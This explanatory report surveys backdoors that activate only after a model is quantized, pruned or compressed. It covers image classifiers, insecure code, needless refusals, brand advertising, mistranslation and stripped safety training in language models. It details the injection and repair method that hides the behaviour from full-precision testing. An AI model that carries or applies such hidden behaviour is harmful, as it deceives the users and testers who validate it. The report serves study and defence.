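# Backdoors That Activate Only After a Model Is Quantized, Pruned or Otherwise Converted

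## How models are compressed, and how a backdoor can wait for compression

A transformation-triggered backdoor is harmful behavior that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model so that it stays dormant in the published version and activates only when someone compresses, converts or fine-tunes the model. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer. The victim downloads a model that passes its tests, changes it in one of these routine ways, and then runs a version that differs from the one that passed. Researchers first demonstrated this in image classifiers in 2021 and in large language models in 2024.

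A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. In this report, the full-precision model is the version its publisher releases, with each weight in 32 or 16 bits. The deployed model is the exact version that runs for users, on its actual software and hardware. A transformation is any routine step between the two that changes the weights or how a computer evaluates them. The transformation that attackers have studied most is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values.

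### Why people compress models, and who does it

People compress models mainly to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a laptop that cannot hold the 16-bit version may run the 4-bit version comfortably. People also compress models to save time and electricity. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for each one, so smaller weights make generation faster. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured energy savings of up to a factor of four for 8-bit models over 32-bit ones on short text generation, with negligible loss of accuracy.

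Users often compress models themselves. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, builds several quantization methods into its software library, and the simple ones run on the user's own machine. Other users download a file that somebody else has compressed. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that, among the site's most popular models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. That share presumably understates how common quantization is, since it leaves out people who download a full-precision model and quantize it themselves. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

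A single volunteer can reach more people than the original developer. For the model family in *Darwin Family* (2026), one uploader's compressed copies had about 45,700 downloads by April 2026, compared with about 33,000 for the official files. Such files get little checking. Patodiya (*Broken on Arrival*, 2026) found no record of functional testing in the registries examined, then ran all 305 eligible files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. If nobody noticed these failures, it seems unlikely that anybody had checked the files for subtler faults.

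Hosting companies, which run open models on their own servers and sell access, also compress models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text from the weights Meta had released, and a statistical test found differences in 11 of the services. The test cannot tell quantization from other causes, such as a watermark or a wrongly set parameter, but it shows that customers were often not getting the released model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, lets customers filter hosts by precision, from 4 bits to 32, with a separate category for "unknown". Customers who set no filter may be sent to a host in any category.

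### Rounding a block of four weights

The simplest way to quantize a model is to split its weights into blocks and round each block separately. Suppose a block holds four weights, 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, and each must be stored in 4 bits, which can encode the 16 integers from −8 to 7. The software first computes the block's scale, which is the gap between neighboring allowed values. By the standard formula, given in *LQ-LoRA* (2023), the scale for *b* bits is the largest magnitude in the block divided by 2^(*b*−1) − 1. Here that is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The software divides each weight by 0.1, rounds to the nearest integer, and stores the four integers along with the scale. To run the model, it multiplies the integers by the scale.

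| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Rounding leaves the largest weight unchanged, because that weight set the scale, and changes the others by at most half a step, 0.05. Some papers write the same procedure differently. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) divides each weight by the largest magnitude, 0.70, so that every weight lands between −1 and 1, and then picks the nearest value from a fixed list. The result is identical when the listed values are evenly spaced, but this notation also covers formats with unevenly spaced values.

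One unusually large weight reduces the precision of the others that share its scale. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would grow to 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to 0. Quantizers therefore work in blocks, typically of 32 to 128 weights according to Basta. Smaller blocks improve accuracy but require storing more scales. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) gives a size of roughly 4.25 bits per weight for one 4-bit format with a scale for every 128 weights.

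### Simple rounding and optimization-based quantization

The procedure above is simple rounding, also called zero-shot quantization. It applies a fixed rule and needs no data or search. Optimization-based quantization instead searches for integers and scales that keep some measure of error low.

Some of these methods use only the weights. Given the integers 7, 3, −1 and 0, the scale that minimizes the total squared error over the four weights is about 0.1008, not 0.1. This reduces the error only slightly, but it matters to an attacker because the scale now depends on every weight in the block, not just the largest.

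Other methods also use calibration data, which is sample text or images that show which weights matter in practice. Suppose a neuron multiplies the four weights by the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 2 and adds the results. The original weights give 0.97, and simple rounding gives 0.90, an error of 0.07. Storing −0.12 as 0 instead of −1 makes that weight less accurate, but the sum becomes 1.00 and the error drops to 0.03. A calibrated method makes such trade-offs across many sample inputs, so a different sample can lead to different stored integers.

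Calibration can decide whether a model works at all. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven broken Ollama files from the original weights and got exact matches, so those five were faithful uncalibrated conversions, not corrupt files. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the affected models, adding calibration with the same published weights and nominal precision raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks at three of the four levels where it had failed.

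The formats that come up most often are these:

- LLM.int8(), from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, rounds to 8-bit integers but handles in 16 bits the roughly 0.1% of feature dimensions with extreme values.
- NF4, from *QLoRA* (2023), has 16 allowed values, spaced so that bell-curve-distributed weights use each about equally often.
- FP4 takes its allowed values from 4-bit floating-point numbers, which lie closer together near zero.
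- GPTQ, as *QDA* (2026) describes it, rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns still to come so as to cancel the error, guided by calibration data.
- AWQ uses calibration data to find the weights that meet large inputs, and scales those weights up before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, the engine underneath Ollama, and can hold models quantized by simple rounding or by optimization, with or without calibration data.

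The first three are simple rounding, and users commonly apply them at home. Optimization takes more computation, so one party usually does it once and distributes the result. GGUF's most popular family of types, the k-quants, search for good scales and need no calibration data. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) counted over 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face.

### Pruning

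Pruning shrinks a model by setting the weights that seem least important to zero, or by removing whole parts of the network. The oldest measure of importance is magnitude. Pruning half of the four-weight block by magnitude zeroes −0.12 and 0.04 and leaves 0.70 and 0.31 unchanged. Newer methods also use calibration data to score weights.

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The matrices keep their size, so the model runs faster only with software or hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole layers or other blocks, producing a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware, but it typically causes a larger drop in accuracy or requires extensive retraining (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025, *Fewer Weights, More Problems*). Unstructured pruning can zero half the weights, a common target, generally without retraining, so someone who has just downloaded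 a model is more likely to choose it. vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, supports three such methods.

### Ordinary backdoors and backdoors that wait

An ordinary backdoor makes a model misbehave only in response to an input trigger, a phrase or image patch that the attacker chose in advance. A face-recognition system might identify anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses as an administrator and work correctly for everyone else. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses the two standard measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right, and for a good backdoor it matches that of a model without one. ASR is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's intended behavior; for an ordinary backdoor, those inputs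 carry the trigger. If the model assigns 97 of 100 images with the patch to the attacker's chosen class, the ASR is 97%.

An ordinary backdoor is hard to find because the tester does not know the trigger, but it is already active in the model under test. A tester who happened on the right input, or a tool that searched for one, would expose it. A transformation-triggered backdoor cannot be exposed this way before the model is converted, because the trigger does not work yet. Ma and colleagues require their full-precision model to classify every image correctly, including images with the trigger. The trigger may work only after quantization, and accuracy on clean images must stay high then too. A backdoor that quantization activates is called a quantization-conditioned backdoor.

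The image attack of Ma and colleagues therefore needs both the transformation and an input trigger. Many attacks on language models need only the transformation, so the deployed model misbehaves on ordinary requests. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) contrast these attacks with "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears in the input. For attacks without an input trigger, ASR is the share of ordinary requests on which the model does what the attacker wanted, such as inserting a brand name into an answer. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and coding replace clean accuracy.

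Compression discards information, which gives the attacker somewhere to hide the behavior. Many of the attacks first train the harmful behavior into the model (injection) and then hide it in the full-precision version (repair). The repair has to rely on details that compression will destroy, such as the difference between 0.31 and 0.29, which both become 3 in the block above, or the values of weights that pruning will zero.

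### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of these attacks share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what each party can do. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes an early version, in which a user downloads a pre-trained model as is and quantizes it to save space. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses nearly the same threat model for language models.

The attacker starts with a pretrained model, has the resources to fine-tune it, and publishes the result. The attacker cannot modify the quantization tools, but most are public, so the attacker can study them and test the conversion before publishing. After publication the attacker has no control over the model and cannot be sure that the user will quantize it. Egashira and colleagues point out that it therefore makes sense to target the most popular methods. With pruning, the attacker also does not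 know what share of the weights the user will remove or which calibration data they will choose. Dardini and colleagues distinguish this outsider from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the target method in advance and so has an easier task.

The user tests the published model before converting it. Dardini and colleagues call this a "validation–deployment gap" and list four conditions for an attack to succeed: security testing happens at full precision, quantization happens later on the user's hardware, the harmful behavior looks like an ordinary weakness of the model, and standard quality scores stay acceptable. The first condition is the easiest for a user to break, because they can also test the deployed model.

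Ma and colleagues gave three reasons why users would not test a quantized model for backdoors. Detection tools of the time expected 32-bit models, and some needed internal values that a quantized phone model does not expose. Running an 8-bit model on an ordinary PC was very slow, at about six seconds per image on their machine. Each way of quantizing a model also produces another model to inspect. The first two reasons are weaker now, at least for language models, because anyone can put test questions to a quantized model on a laptop, usually with fewer computing resources than the original needs. The third still holds. *Mind the Gap* covers nine k-quant types, so a volunteer who offers one model in all of them has nine files to test.

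With GGUF, the person who tests a model may not be the person who uses it. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues describe a setting where an attacker publishes a full-precision model, an honest volunteer converts and re-uploads it, and a third person downloads the converted file, expecting it to behave like the original.

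## Image classifiers that misclassify only after quantization

Four research groups reported quantization-conditioned backdoors in small image classifiers in 2021. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021), posted as a preprint in April, covered pruning as well as quantization. Ma and colleagues posted their preprint in August. In *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) presented their attack as the first of its kind and reported a success rate of nearly 100% after quantization. They also pointed out that a dormant backdoor makes it hard for a victim to trace the attack to the model's supplier. Hong and colleagues' method, published in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, is the simplest to explain.

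### One set of weights, two behaviors

Quantization always changes a model's answers a little, so Hong and colleagues checked whether these accidental differences were large enough to exploit. They trained 40 classifiers with ordinary backdoors, and quantization changed the attack success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average, so an attacker has to train the model specifically to behave differently after quantization.

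Their starting point was quantization-aware training, a standard method that simulates rounding while the model trains, so that the model learns to tolerate it. Hong and colleagues kept the procedure and reversed the goal. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and for the backdoor they used this loss:

CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · Σ [ α · CE(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*) + β · CE(*Q*(*x*ₜ), *y*ₜ) ]

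Here *f* is the full-precision model and *Q* is its quantized version. *x* is an ordinary image with correct label *y*, *x*ₜ is an image with the input trigger, and *y*ₜ is the class the attacker wants. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the stated label a high probability.

- CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) keeps the full-precision model accurate on ordinary images.
- CE(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*) makes the full-precision model classify images correctly even when they carry the trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant.
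- CE(*Q*(*x*ₜ), *y*ₜ) makes the quantized model give the attacker's answer to those same images.

The constants λ, α and β weight the terms. The sum runs over several bit-widths, so one model can carry a backdoor that works at both 8 and 4 bits. Since *f* and *Q* come from the same weights, training has to find weights whose rounding errors together change the predicted class whenever the trigger is present.

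The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The ASR for three standard networks was:

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

A clean model would presumably have an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's class. By that standard, the backdoor was almost perfectly hidden in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. It was less well hidden in VGG16, where rounding to 8 bits did not activate it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, repeated the experiment and found the same exception, with VGG16's ASR at 12.8% at 8 bits and 90.3% at 4 bits.

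The loss has no term for the quantized model's accuracy on ordinary images, but the backdoored ResNet18 still scored 88.6% on them at 4 bits. A clean ResNet18 scored 84.7% at 4 bits. The backdoored model probably did better because its training had included rounding.

With small changes to the loss, Hong and colleagues produced other attacks that need no input trigger. The crudest made the model useless once quantized. At 8 bits, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. A narrower attack targeted a single class. ResNet18's accuracy on that class fell from 98.9% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other nine stayed at 92.4%. The narrowest attack changed the model's answer for one chosen image. With VGG16, this worked in all ten attempts at 8 bits, and overall accuracy was 85.6% both before and after quantization, so comparing the two scores would not have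 revealed the attack. With MobileNetV2, it worked in only one of ten attempts at 8 bits, but in all ten at 4 bits.

The attacker can also be someone other than the model's publisher. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious. Those five raised the attack success rate on the 4-bit version from 20% to 81%, while the rate on the full-precision version stayed below 20%.

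### A two-stage attack on commercial tools

Ma and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on commercial software as users run it. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices, which was on more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020. They also attacked PyTorch Mobile, Facebook's equivalent, then in beta.

They began with a joint loss much like the one above but could not get it to train reliably. Partway through training, the 8-bit model's accuracy dropped, then fluctuated along with its ASR, and they found no stopping point at which both were high. They attribute this to a conflict between the loss terms. The same weights have to classify a triggered image correctly before quantization and misclassify it after quantization changes them slightly, so an update that helps one behavior tends to damage the other. They noted that Tian and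 colleagues, who also trained jointly, had reported an average ASR of 88.4% for one network, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points.

Evans and Tanner's replication, which also used joint training, suggests that the instability is real but occasional. They ran each experiment five times. In seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the standard deviation of the 8-bit ASR was below 2 points. In the eighth, the mean was 73.4% and the standard deviation was 47.5 points, so some runs worked almost perfectly and others failed almost completely.

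Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by training in two stages, injection and repair. They first put an ordinary backdoor into the full-precision model, and the quantized version inherited it. They then retrained the full-precision model to classify triggered images correctly while holding the quantized version fixed.

The four-weight block from the previous section shows how that is possible. Its scale is 0.1, so any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes the integer 3. Retraining can move the weight 0.31 to 0.27 without changing the quantized model. But if retraining also raised the largest weight from 0.70 to 0.77, the scale would become 0.11 and 0.27 would round to 2. The attack therefore keeps the scales fixed and lets each weight move by at most half a step. After every update, the training program pulls back any weight that has moved too far, a technique called projected gradient descent.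 The half-step limit guarantees an unchanged integer only for weights that start on a whole number of steps. The weight 0.31 could still drift to 0.36 and become 4, so the loss also penalizes changes in the stored integers.

Each weight moves only a tiny amount, but a network has millions of weights, and together these changes are enough to remove the backdoor from the full-precision model. Training is stable because the quantized behavior is already in place when the second stage starts, and only the full-precision behavior still has to change.

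Ma and colleagues tested three networks on each of three image collections, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In all nine cases, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.2% and 1.0% at full precision after the second stage, and rose to between 98.8% and 100% after conversion with the standard TensorFlow Lite tool. Accuracy on ordinary images was within a quarter of a percentage point of a clean 8-bit model's. On PyTorch Mobile, the ASR rose from 0.7% to 99.5% with both the PC and phone engines.

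They reported the attack to Google. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not fix the problem, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general. (Some later defenses do work by changing how the weights are rounded.)

Ma and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch that would push every image into a given class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small patch. It raised one alarm on the nine full-precision models, which identified the wrong classes, and four on the quantized models. When they used a subtler trigger that works only on images from certain classes, all four detectors missed the backdoor even in the quantized model. Running a detector on the deployed model is therefore better than running it on the full-precision one, but a clean result is still weak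 evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing worked better. It moves many stored integers to their neighbors, such as from 54 to 53 or 55, which breaks the backdoor and hardly affects accuracy. More noise brings the backdoor back, because it undoes the adjustments of the second stage and the full-precision model itself starts to respond to the trigger. Still more noise damages everything. Ma and colleagues recommend the method because it is easy and takes little computation, but a user who doesn't have the trigger can't check whether the amount of noise is right. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, noise about as large as the rounding error left the ASR at around 99%. It isn't clear why the two attacks differ. Fine-tuning the whole network on a small part of the original training data did remove Hong and colleagues' backdoor, but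 someone who has just downloaded a model may not have that data.

### Whether the backdoor carries over to a different quantizer

An attacker who guesses the wrong quantizer can still succeed if the victim's quantizer rounds the weights in the same way. TensorFlow Lite has several modes that round weights identically and differ only in how they handle activations, the values passed from one layer to the next. Ma and colleagues trained their attack for one mode, and its ASR in two others was at least 99.4%. The choice of calibration data did not affect the attack either, because TensorFlow Lite uses that data only to set the range of the activations. When they calibrated a CIFAR-10 model with pictures of traffic signs, its accuracy fell by about two points, but the ASR was still 100%.

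The results are more mixed when the weights themselves round differently. Some quantizers use one scale for a whole layer, and others use one for each channel, a small group of weights within the layer. Hong and colleagues found that a backdoor trained for channel-by-channel scales also activated under layer-wide ones, but not the other way round. They also tried three quantizers with extra steps to reduce error. Two left the 8-bit ASR at about 99%. The third cut it to 25%, mostly because it clips extreme activations. With clipping switched off, the ASR was 88%.

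Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, tested the question most directly. Their attack needs no input trigger: once someone quantizes the model, it assigns every image to the attacker's class. They trained it for each of three quantizers in turn and then applied all three to each model. One of the three, a ternary quantizer, allows each weight only three possible values. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was:

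| Attack trained for | Default quantizer applied | DoReFa-Net applied | Ternary quantizer applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default quantizer | 85.2% | 51.3% | 83.6% |
| DoReFa-Net | 0.1% | 87.0% | 45.3% |
| Ternary quantizer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 86.1% |

With the matching quantizer, all three models sent 100% of images to the attacker's class. The ASR in the table is lower because Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure that also considers how the full-precision model treated each image. With a different quantizer, the attack did nearly as well in one case out of six, about half as well in two, and failed in three. Attacks trained for the other two quantizers worked at least partly on the ternary one, but the attack trained for the ternary quantizer failed on both of the others. This is likely because ternary rounding changes the weights so much that an attack can come to depend on changes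 that finer rounding never makes.

This is one small experiment on one image collection, but it is consistent with the other results. An attacker who wants to reach many users has to train for many quantizers at once, as Hong and colleagues had already done for bit-widths. The attacks on language models from 2024 onward used the same two stages as Ma and colleagues and had to address this problem separately for each format.

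### How large a weight change has to be

These experiments showed that rounding can flip a model's answer, but not how much rounding it takes. Evans and Tanner derived a lower limit in January 2026. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin, γ, is the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of the runner-up. The second quantity in the limit is the sensitivity, *L*, the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the weights. A change Δθ in the weights can flip the answer only if

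‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · *L*)

where ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The √2 is there because the correct score can fall while the rival score rises, which closes the gap faster than moving either score alone. A confident answer from an insensitive model can therefore survive a lot of compression. The formula also helps explain how 8-bit rounding can be enough for an attack, even though it barely changes any single weight. If a million weights each move by 0.001, the total change is 1.

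Evans and Tanner also give an exact formula for the smallest sufficient change to a single layer, provided that one can work backward through the later layers from a desired output. For one image, this change equals the shift needed in that layer's output divided by the size of the layer's input. They checked the formula on a small five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip an answer. Every successful flip used a change at least as large as the calculated minimum.

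They then tried the general limit on a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates, using one image with a margin of 2.55. With 10% of the weights pruned, the margin could move by at most 1.61, so the answer could not flip. At 11% the limit was 5.40, so a flip became possible, but the answer did not change until 17%, when the limit was 72.87. In this case, at least, the limit was safe but very cautious. It also depends on an estimate of *L* and applies to one image at a time. A user worried about a backdoor would need to apply it to images with the trigger, which the user doesn't have.

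### Backdoors activated by low-rank compression

Evans and Tanner also showed that low-rank compression, like quantization and pruning, can activate a backdoor. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and the number of patterns is the matrix's rank. Low-rank compression keeps only the strongest patterns, which saves memory because each pattern takes few numbers to store.

They used a joint loss like that of Hong and colleagues, but with low-rank compression of the network's last layer instead of rounding. On CIFAR-10, reducing that layer's rank from 10 to 8 raised the attack success rate from about 10% to between 95% and 98%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing the rank from 200 to 190 raised the attack success rate from below 1% to at least 98%.

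Measurements on individual images show that the strong patterns contained the backdoor and that the weak ones corrected for it until compression removed them. One triggered image had a margin of 8.21 in favor of the correct class. The four weakest patterns contributed 15.06 to that margin, so the six strongest alone favored the wrong class by 6.85. A clean image had a margin of 19.24, to which the four weakest patterns contributed only 6.00, so it kept its correct label without them.

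The method worked less well on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, which Evans and Tanner trained to answer questions about short texts. When they compressed only the last layer, the ASR rose from 45.5% to 86.0%, so the backdoor already worked nearly half the time at full precision. When they compressed one matrix in every block, the ASR rose from 14.0% to 99.5%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87.5% to 55.0%. A version with an ordinary backdoor stayed at 91.0% accuracy under the same compression, so a user who tested the compressed model would have had good reason to suspect a problem.

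## The 2024 attack on language models quantized by simple rounding

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (NeurIPS 2024), Egashira and colleagues extended the two-stage attack of Ma and colleagues from small image classifiers to language models with up to 7 billion weights. Their attack needs no input trigger and targets three simple-rounding formats, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Their main technical change was to calculate exactly how far the repair may move each weight.

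### The range in which a weight can move

The attacker first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of the harmful behavior, which makes it harmful both at full precision and after quantization. The attacker then computes, for each weight, the range of values that the quantizer would round to the same stored value. Finally, the attacker retrains the full-precision model on examples of good behavior, keeping every weight in its range with projected gradient descent, as Ma and colleagues did.

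Let *M* be the largest magnitude in a block, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the allowed values, as fractions of *M*. The quantizer picks *a*ₖ for every weight *w* that lies between the midpoints to the neighboring values:

*M* · (*a*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ) / 2 < *w* < *M* · (*a*ₖ + *a*ₖ₊₁) / 2

In the four-weight block from the background section, *M* is 0.70 and the list runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/7. The weight 0.31 becomes 3/7. The midpoints between 3/7 and its neighbors, 2/7 and 4/7, are 5/14 and 1/2. Multiplied by 0.70, they are 0.25 and 0.35.

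| Weight | Stored integer | Range that leaves the quantized block unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7 | fixed, because it sets the scale |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

If the block had a second weight that rounded to 7, that weight could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.70. A higher value would make it the largest in the block and change the scale.

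Ma and colleagues had penalized changes in the stored integers, which exact ranges make unnecessary. Egashira and colleagues tested both methods on StarCoder-1b, a small model for writing code, which they had trained to write insecure code once quantized. With exact ranges alone, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any quantized version, and the repair took under an hour and a half. Adding the penalty widened the gap to 56.9 points but lengthened the repair to over 41 hours. With ordinary fine-tuning and neither method, the gap disappeared because the repair carried over to the quantized versions.

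### Why the harm is certain to survive and the repair is not certain to work

If every weight stays in its range and the largest weight in each block stays fixed, the quantizer computes the same scales and stores the same integers as before the repair. The quantized model is then identical to the quantized version of the harmful model from the first step. This also holds when the user chooses NF4's option to compress the scales, since the scales have not changed. Simple rounding leaves some parts of a language model unquantized. The attack freezes those parts because any repair to them would carry over to the quantized model.

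There is no such proof for the repair, because the ranges might contain no well-behaved model, or training might fail to find one. Egashira and colleagues could show only by experiment that it worked on the models they tried.

The guarantee also assumes that the user quantizes the published weights as they are. Fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights first can push them across a rounding boundary.

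An attacker who wants to cover several formats at once computes a range for each format and keeps the weight where all the ranges overlap. The overlap is never empty, because every range contains the weight's starting value. With 8 bits and the same largest weight, the step shrinks to 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, and 0.31 may move only between 0.306 and 0.311. That range lies entirely inside the 4-bit one, but some weights' 8-bit ranges extend beyond their 4-bit ranges. For example, a weight of 0.2505 can fall to 0.248 without changing its 8-bit integer, but its 4-bit integer changes from 3 to 2. To preserve both integers, the attacker has to keep that weight between 0.2500 and 0.2508.

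### Insecure code, needless refusals and advertising

Egashira and colleagues tested three harmful behaviors, each time with one released model that had to work under all three formats.

For insecure code, they adapted SafeCoder, a published method that trains a model toward secure examples of code and away from vulnerable ones. They swapped the two sets of examples for the injection and used the method as intended for the repair. The test covered four common weaknesses in Python code, including SQL injection, where a program lets a user's input run as a database command. An automated code analyzer then checked the programs that each model wrote. The table gives the share without the weakness in question, so lower is worse:

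| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

Three of the four attacked models wrote more secure code at full precision than the originals did, so a security-minded user comparing published models might have preferred the attacked one. Quantization alone does not explain why the attacked models' code then became so much less secure. When Egashira and colleagues quantized the original StarCoder-3b and Phi-2, between 70% and 78% of the code these models wrote was still secure.

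The attacked models remained useful, though sometimes less so than clean ones. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, the quantized StarCoder-3b solved about 20%, the same as the original. The quantized Phi-2 solved 42% to 44%, compared with 48% to 52% for a clean Phi-2 in the same formats. A user with both sets of Phi-2 scores could have noticed the gap, but would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

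The second behavior was over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests and gives a plausible excuse. The third was advertising, in which it works the name McDonald's into its answers. For both, Egashira and colleagues injected the behavior with altered answers from earlier research and repaired the model with normal ones. They then sent each model 1,500 ordinary requests. GPT-4 judged which answers were refusals with a stated reason, and a text search counted the brand name. The attack success rates were:

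| Model and behavior | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2, over-refusal | 0.7% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2b, over-refusal | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-2b, advertising | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, advertising | 0.3% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |

Phi-3-mini's extensive safety training evidently gave it no protection. This is not surprising, because such training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and mentioning a brand name in a dinner-party suggestion is not dangerous.

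In every row, the behavior was almost perfectly hidden before quantization, but afterward it appeared in as few as a quarter of the answers. Since the repair cannot affect the quantized model, the lower rates must come from the injection. Later researchers improved the attack most by changing the injection step.

### Why some models were easier to attack

Egashira and colleagues found that the attack opened a gap between the full-precision and quantized models of up to 80 percentage points in Phi-2 and up to 56 in StarCoder-1b. They attribute the difference to the sizes of the weights. The largest weight in a block sets the scale, so a model with more large weights has wider ranges within which the repair can adjust them. The average range was 0.00075 wide in Phi-2 and 0.00044 in StarCoder-1b.

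This comparison is weaker than it looks because the average weight was also larger in Phi-2, at 0.0235 compared with 0.0136. Relative to the weights, the ranges were about equally wide in both models, at roughly 3%. The range also affects only the repair, so it cannot explain why the quantized StarCoder-1b still wrote more secure code than the quantized Phi-2.

Varying the range within one model gives better evidence, which shows that tighter ranges make the repair harder and coarser formats are easier to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues attacked StarCoder-1b for FP4 or NF4 alone, the full-precision model wrote secure code about 95% of the time. The figure was 84.0% for LLM.int8() alone, which has finer steps, and 79.8% for all three formats together. In Phi-2, it was about 98% in all four cases, which suggests that even the overlapping ranges left more room than the repair needed.

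An attacker who targets only one format risks missing users who choose another. Dardini and colleagues measured this risk in 2026 with two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100. They applied the three-step attack so that the quantized models would swap words such as "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. In their main experiment, the released models swapped none of these terms at full precision and 56% to 85% of them after quantization. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the behavior easier to learn.

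They then built versions for 8-bit quantization alone and ran them in other formats:

| Model | 8 bits (the target) | NF4 | FP4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB-200 | 84% | 46% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% |

NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, yet one preserved about half of the attack on NLLB-200 and the other almost none. A user therefore cannot predict from the number of bits alone whether an attack will carry over.

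### Q-Misalign, which hides a loss of safety training

Chat models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on writing malware. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) designed an attack, Q-Misalign, that removes this safety training from the quantized model while the full-precision model still refuses. They also wanted the attack to survive fine-tuning, because many users fine-tune a downloaded model for their own task before they quantize it.

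The injection is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers. Most of the changes are in the repair, whose objective has four parts:

- The first lowers the probability of the harmful answers, relative to the model that came out of the injection.
- The second teaches the model to answer the same requests with a refusal.
- The third preserves its performance on ordinary tasks.
- The fourth penalizes any difference between the quantized weights before and after the repair, and projected gradient descent limits how far the weights can move.

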